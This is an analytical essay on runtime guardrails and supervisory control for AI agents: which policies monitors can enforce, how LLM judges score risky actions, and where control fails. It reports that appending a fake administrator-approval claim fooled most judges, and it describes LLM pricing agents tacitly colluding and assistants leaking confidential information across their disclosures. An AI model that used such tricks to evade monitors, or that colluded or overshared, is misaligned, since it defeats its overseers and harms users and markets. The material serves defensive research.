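V(z) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does its best to stay safe. If V(z) is negative, failure is unavoidable. States with a negative value correspond to those the synthesis algorithm deletes as unsafe. Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a simulator to estimate this value for each possible action. The training averages over random outcomes, whereas synthesis uses the worst case. If the estimate for the proposed action is negative, the guardrail intervenes and chooses an action with a high estimate.

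They measured how often the agent avoided failure and completed its task in three simulated domains:

| Task | Comparison | Learned guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a car past obstacles | GPT-5 with minimal reasoning 39.5%; guardrail with exact positions 85.2% | 77.3% |
| Keeping a shopping cart under $50 | Same small model without the training 62.5%; GPT-4o 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Advising a simulated driver | Driver alone 44.9% | 64.2% |
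| Advising a driver who heeds only urgent warnings | Driver alone 26.4% | 41.6% |

The shopping test had only eight starting carts, so 87.5% means seven successes. In the advice tests, the guardrail received the correct steering action and only had to persuade the driver, another language model, to take it.

Pandya and colleagues also tried a guardrail that could only stop the car. It had the lowest failure rate because stopping ended the simulation, but the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail. Adding a good recovery policy hardly helped, because the guardrail had learned to recognize only actions that cause a crash at the next step, when it was often too late to steer away. A rule that intervenes only at the second *run* event has the same problem.

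### Learned and proven foresight

The learned guardrail needs no list of states and can work from ordinary text. But it needs a simulator that shows which actions end badly, and it must be retrained for each new safety rule. In the steering test, it flagged only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy would fail to save the car. A correctly synthesized supervisor misses no such action if the plant model is right.

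If the engineer wrongly believes that the harness can hold back queued jobs and therefore classes the *run* events as controllable, the algorithm produces the solution with eight joint states. That solution admits *call2*, so the releases can collide despite the proof. A monitor trained on real deployments might reveal the mistake, but only if the data contain collisions. After 300 overlapping releases without a collision, the true collision rate could still be about 1% at the 95% confidence level.

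Learned probabilities also depend on the agent that produced the data. They may no longer hold after the company changes the model, or after an injected instruction causes the agent to take a sequence of actions that was rare in training. A synthesized supervisor accounts for every sequence in the plant model, however rare, so it suits deployments, payments and other actions whose possible sequences engineers can list. Learning is better suited to driving from a text description, because nobody can write a small automaton that covers everything that might happen on the road.

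Where a plant model exists, a learned monitor can still help by choosing among the calls the supervisor permits. Its errors may waste time or leave a task unfinished, but they cannot cause a violation that the supervisor would have prevented.

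## Requirements that a supervisor cannot enforce

A supervisor cannot enforce some requirements even if the plant model is correct and no event bypasses the harness. For example, it can refuse a payment, but it cannot make an agent send the receipt.

### Forbidding and requiring

A *safety property* states that something bad never happens, for example "Two releases never happen at once." If a run violates it, some finite initial part of that run already rules out every continuation that would satisfy the property. A *liveness property* can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of events. "Agent 2 eventually gets the slot" is a liveness property because agent 2 may still get the slot however long it has waited.

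Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it just before it breaks a rule. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, because the decision to stop a program can depend only on the steps it has taken so far. In one of the paper's examples, a customer pays a seller for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until the customer has been served, but it cannot prevent the seller from doing nothing.

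In July 2026, Ray proved a sharper result for AI agents whose actions are irreversible. A gate decides on each proposed action before it takes effect, and it has to meet two demands. It must be *sound*, so that the actions carried out never violate the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be *transparent*, which means that it leaves an agent alone as long as the agent's proposals comply. If at least one sequence satisfies the policy, such a gate exists if and only if

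1. the policy is a safety property, and
2. an automaton of the kind the gate runs on can recognize the finite sequences that are still acceptable.

If both conditions hold, the gate runs the automaton and blocks every action that would take the automaton to a bad state. To see why the first condition is necessary, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then some infinite sequence violates the policy even though every finite beginning of that sequence could still be continued in a way that satisfies it. At each step, the gate's record matches that of a compliant agent, so transparency requires the gate to allow the next action, and it ends up allowing the whole violating sequence.

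Ray's counterexample is the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A compliant agent pays and then confirms, so a transparent gate has to allow the payment. But another agent may pay and never confirm, and the gate cannot reverse a payment it has allowed. Letting the gate replace actions or decide at random does not help.

An *edit automaton*, a more powerful monitor from earlier work, can enforce this policy by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both, but this works only for actions that can be delayed. A designer who controls the payment service could get the same effect by splitting the payment into a reservation and a transfer, much like the two-step rollout. The policy then becomes "no transfer without a confirmation", which is an ordinary safety property.

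Supervisory control does not require transparency, so a supervisor could also satisfy Ray's policy by refusing all payments. If the designer marks only states with no unconfirmed payments, a nonblocking supervisor ensures that a confirmation always remains possible, though the agent may never send it. Only a supervisor that can force events could itself send the confirmation.

### Deadlines

Some safety properties are also unenforceable. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because any violation occurs at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot prevent one by stopping time. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before it reaches the limit.

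Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this observation into a theorem by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe, such as clock ticks. A policy is enforceable if and only if it permits the empty sequence, an algorithm can recognize the beginnings of permitted sequences, and every violation becomes irreparable at an action that the monitor can prevent. The table compares two of their examples with Ray's:

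| Requirement | Safety property? | Enforceable as written? |
|---|---|---|
| No login for three time units after a failure | Yes | Yes, by refusing the login |
| A delivery within three time units of each request | Yes | No, because a clock tick completes the violation |
| A confirmation at some point after each payment | No | No |

For finite sequences, a policy meets the condition on violations exactly when it contains all its own prefixes and is controllable, as Ramadge and Wonham had required 25 years earlier. Basin and colleagues mention that control theory has similar classes of actions. Their theorem also covers infinite sequences, and they give an algorithm that checks whether a policy is enforceable. The problem is PSPACE-complete for policies given as finite automata, though it is easy if the automaton is deterministic. It is undecidable for automata with an unlimited stack.

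Synthesis looks for the largest part of the policy that a supervisor can enforce, but for deadlines that part may be useless. Suppose every deployment must end within ten minutes of its call. The harness cannot stop time from passing or end a slow job, so the only safe supervisor refuses every call. A useful supervisor would need the power to end a job early.

### Counting and unlimited data

A finite automaton also cannot represent some safety properties. Gu and Zhu prove this for the rule that executions never exceed approvals, which, like the unlimited buffer in the first section, needs infinitely many states.

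Real tool calls carry data, such as recipients and amounts, and nobody can list all possible recipients in advance. Ray's gates therefore use automata with extra memory, which can store a few data values and keep a separate counter for each recipient. To enforce a daily spending cap, the gate keeps one counter for each recipient per day and refuses any transfer that would take that counter over the cap. A trusted clock has to supply the date.

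Extra memory makes such policies harder to check before use. The most basic check is whether a policy is *nontrivial*, meaning that it forbids something. A policy that forbids nothing probably contains a mistake. Ray shows that no algorithm can perform this check for every policy with two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero.

The proof uses a simple computer whose only memory is two such counters. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program for this computer ever halts. Ray turns the program into a policy in which each event executes one instruction. The policy forbids the event that would make the program halt, so it forbids something exactly when the program halts. Enforcing the policy is still easy, since the gate only has to execute one instruction per event.

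The check is decidable and needs only polynomial memory if the counters never decrease, each recipient has separate counters, and the policy compares counters only with fixed numbers. With a cap of 50, for example, every total above 50 has the same effect, so the checking program needs to distinguish only finitely many values. It also needs to examine only one recipient, because recipients do not affect one another. Policies of this kind include spending caps, rate limits, authentication before access, and a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked permission.

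The requirement that executions never exceed approvals falls outside this class because it compares two counts. A monitor place can still enforce it, but Gu and Zhu must assume that the whole net has finitely many markings to synthesize a supervisor for the remaining rules.

### Requirements about meaning

"Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" is a safety property, and a two-state automaton could enforce it if the harness could reliably identify which emails contain personal data. In practice, the harness has to get a risk score for each action from a *judge*, like the language models in Ray's gate experiment, and refuse actions whose score reaches a threshold.

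A lower threshold misses fewer violations but refuses more harmless actions. With fixed information about an action, each rate of missed violations has a minimum possible rate of false refusals. Ray derives this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. Combining several judges or adding more software around them cannot lower this minimum unless it brings in new information.

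The chance of a miss also grows with the number of attempted violations. If a judge misses each violation with 5% probability, independently of the others, and an agent attempts 20, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Ray compared 23 judges on 132 short texts from the AgentDojo benchmark, 97 of them ordinary user requests and 35 of them attackers' goals. One measure was the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen request, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The judges ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models did not consistently do better. With so few texts, Ray could not show that any judge was better than Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model that reached 0.813.

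Ray then set each judge's threshold using half of the texts, aiming to keep missed violations below a target, and tested it on the other half. The results for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over 500 random splits, show how expensive a low target can be:

| Target for missed violations | Violations missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 1% | 78% |

At the 5% target, all 23 judges refused everything, more because there was too little data than because of the judges' quality. The method sorts the scores of the *n* known violations and sets the threshold at the *k*th lowest, where *k* is (*n* + 1) times the target, rounded down. With half of the 35 violations, *n* is 17 or 18, so *k* is zero and the method has to refuse everything. A 5% target needs at least 19 known violations, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999.

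The comparison probably understates how well judges can perform. Many of them were small or older models, and they saw only the text of a request, although some attackers' goals look harmless without context. In a separate test, Ray showed three Qwen models pairs of cases with the same tool call and texts, differing only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, gave the unauthorized case the higher score in 116 of 123 pairs. The 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest.

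Attackers can also add text meant to mislead the judge. Ray appended a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. The results for the other three, two of them Claude models, were inconclusive.

A supervisor can still use a judge. The designer can model the judge's verdict as an uncontrollable event and forbid sending an email until the judge has cleared it. The proof then covers the order of verdicts and emails, but not whether the verdicts are right. Spending caps and revocations are safer in this respect because they don't depend on the judge and persuasive text cannot change them.

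### Legal steps that add up to harm

In other cases, every step is permitted and the harm comes from a step's content or from the combination of steps. Gu and Zhu exclude several such harms from their guarantee, including a patch with a hidden backdoor, a secret in the arguments of a permitted call and a human's approval of a malicious file. Coloured marks can tie a payment to a known recipient and amount, but they cannot catch the backdoor because the approval was for that patch.

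*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes an underwriting system in which any account with three or more material exceptions must go to a higher authority. Several components each drop one exception on their own judgment. One, for example, finds that a discrepancy in floor area is within a 5% tolerance. By the time the system counts the exceptions, only one remains, so no one escalates the case. Each component stayed within its authority, so checking the steps individually reveals nothing wrong.

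A rule on the joint event sequence can prevent this. The harness could count exceptions when components first raise them and require escalation when the count reaches three. Because the count would never go down, this is one of Ray's tractable policies. However, it would also escalate cases in which the components were right to drop the exceptions.

Designers can treat leaks of information similarly. Schneider's example is a rule that forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) proposes a finer version for AI agents. The software labels data when an agent reads it and keeps a sensitivity level for the session. This level can rise but never fall, and the software revokes later calls that would break a policy at the current level. Such rules also stop some messages that contain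 nothing secret.

Rules of this kind work only if the designer has identified the dangerous combination. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports a case among competing agents, with no attacker involved, in which a monitor of delegated authority missed a harm because it resulted from an authorized action.

### Leaks that no single run shows

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak that no rule on single event sequences captures exactly. A user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when the user is free or busy, but not why. Suppose the assistant offers Tuesday if one busy period is a confidential job interview and Thursday if it is an ordinary meeting, although both days are free in either case. Each offer is acceptable on its own, but the choice between them depends on the confidential reason.

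The requirement therefore concerns pairs of runs. If two runs have the same request and the same free and busy times, the assistant must disclose the same things in both. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this requirement. Any single run satisfies the requirement when considered alone, because there is no other run to compare it with, so flagging it would be a false alarm.

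A legal language has the same limitation, because it classifies each event sequence separately. Removing sequences from a system never violates a safety property but, as Schneider points out, it can create a flow of information. If a harness stopped the assistant from offering Thursday when the busy period was an interview, but not otherwise, its refusals would leak the information it was supposed to protect.

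The designer can enforce a stricter rule instead. The harness could block every disclosure once the assistant has read the reasons, but then the assistant could not propose any meeting. A better option is to treat reading the full calendar as a controllable event, refuse it, and supply only the free and busy times. The assistant's choice then cannot depend on reasons it has never seen. But many tasks require an agent to read confidential material and use only part of it.

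Otherwise, someone has to compare runs, for instance by giving the assistant the same calendar with different reasons. A language model's output is partly random, so this comparison provides only statistical evidence. None of the six guardrail systems that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs. Nine language models approved nearly all the actions in a constructed example when they checked them one by one, but recognized the problem when they saw both runs together.

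Most of the failures that Pandey and colleagues classify are easier to handle, because in their scheme a well-equipped monitor of single runs can cover seven of the eight classes, though one of them only with some false alarms. In one experiment, an agent's combined disclosures exceeded the user's overall consent in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the task made no measurable difference, but one that tracked the combined disclosures eliminated the failure.

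### Prices that nobody agreed on

Sellers can keep prices high without communicating, because each learns that undercutting the others leads to lower prices for everyone. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. They measure it against a competitive benchmark, the prices at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested language-model agents as sellers. "Patient" agents give weight to future profits, while short-sighted ones do not:

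| Sellers | Prices above the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

When the other seller used Q-learning, a simpler learning method, prices stayed close to the benchmark. Collusion between these agents is therefore fragile, but two similar agents in one market can sustain it.

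A supervisor cannot stop the sellers from colluding by refusing any one event. It could block messages between them, but they can collude without messages. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models divided up markets without communicating directly. The supervisor could also enforce a price ceiling, which is an ordinary safety property. But somebody would have to know the competitive price to set the ceiling, and it would also block high prices caused by scarcity or rising costs.

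The recorded prices do not even show whether the agents colluded. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) examined simulated markets with prices above the competitive level. In two markets with low demand, the agents' behaviour was consistent with tacit collusion, although the network also gave them market power. In a third, the agents did not punish a rival that changed its behaviour, so the paper attributes the high prices to market power alone. Telling these cases apart required experiments on how the agents would respond in other circumstances because, as with the calendar, the evidence is not in the recorded run.

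Other remedies change the sellers' incentives or the market itself. Garra (2026) tested three of them on DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the benchmark. Deducting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to the benchmark. Adding a seller that set its prices at random worked best, pushing prices below the benchmark for the enlarged market. Garra calls the evidence preliminary.

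### Does control theory ignore interaction?

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue that control theory suits individual agents but not groups. For groups, they turn to the theory of complex adaptive systems, which studies how simple local behaviour produces patterns such as cascades and social conventions. After surveying three lines of control-theoretic work on language-model agents, they write that "none offers an account of what happens when controlled agents interact". In a table, they describe control theory as "non-compositional", meaning that assurances about single agents do not together provide an assurance about the group.

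The survey by Telukunta and colleagues covers feedback control, which keeps a measured quantity near a target, but not the theory of Ramadge and Wonham. The claim is too strong even for feedback control, because they describe work that gives each feedback loop its own agent and settles conflicts between them by fixed priorities.

The claim is wrong for supervisory control. The plant model for the deployment slot combines both agents, and the collision it rules out could happen only because they interact. The nonconflict condition and the research on decentralized supervision also deal with interaction. "Non-compositional" is partly right because correct modules may conflict, but the theory defines exactly when they do.

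Telukunta and colleagues make a stronger case about interactions that break no rule on events. They cite experiments in which groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents developed shared conventions and collective biases that no individual agent had. A plant model can contain every event through which such a convention or bias forms, but a supervisor also needs a legal language, and nobody can say which of those events should have been illegal. Tacit collusion and the spread of cheating between agents raise the same difficulty.
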